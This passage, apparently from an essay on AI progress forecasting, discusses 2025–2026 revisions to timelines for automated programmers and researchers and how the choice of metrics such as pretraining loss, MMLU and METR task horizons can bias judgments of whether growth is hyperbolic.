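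Kurzweil's predicted date of 2045 has not changed since 2005, while dates based on recent AI data have moved both earlier and later. Progress in 2025 was slower than the most aggressive forecasts. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for task horizons of eight hours by that August, but the leading model managed little more than two. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the takeoff the scenario describes for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent after getting more data.

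During 2026 the dates came closer:

| Published | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: AI that can replace a company's programmers | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland: the same | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo: AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | 50% chance before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |

The first two changes come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which revised the estimated doubling time of task horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. That lowers the threshold without changing the growth curve, so the shift doesn't reflect growth alone.

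The last comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who based it mainly on METR's report on Anthropic. They took the report to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. Either their model, which already included feedback, had therefore underestimated the acceleration, or METR had overestimated it.

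Cotra had a similar experience. In January 2026 she predicted that the best task horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was much too low.

A single jump in the growth rate would bring every forecast date closer once, so forecasts moving closer do not show that growth is hyperbolic. Several of the simple methods in the November update extend recent trends without further acceleration, and they still put the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. As with any absolute horizon, the expectation that it will arrive soon depends mainly on how fast progress is now and how much remains to be done.

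### What people choose to measure

The same AI models can show a break on one measure but not on another. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and stressed that loss leaves this stage out. Someone tracking only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

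In 2026 the disagreement was reversed. OpenAI's loss showed a sharp break, but ECI and METR's capability index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. A model that reasons well at length can do well on tests even if it is mediocre at predicting any single token.

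Chislenko, commenting on Vinge's idea in 1998, remarked that people watch whatever is about to peak. This may be because a quantity attracts attention once it grows fast enough to matter, and by then much of its possible growth has often already happened. Von Foerster extrapolated world population in the decade when its growth rate peaked. MMLU became a standard measure of AI, and scores on it are now close to their ceiling. METR's task horizon became famous shortly before the best models became too capable for its tasks to measure.

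The habit of picking measures because they have just accelerated biases every test of the three models. Such a measure will look hyperbolic when people start to watch it and like an S-curve some years later, even if technology as a whole has grown steadily. OpenAI published its loss record nine months after loss began to fall steeply, so the steep fall may have influenced the choice of measure. The AI models it trains from now on will be a fairer test if it keeps reporting their loss on the same sample of code after the curve stops being remarkable.
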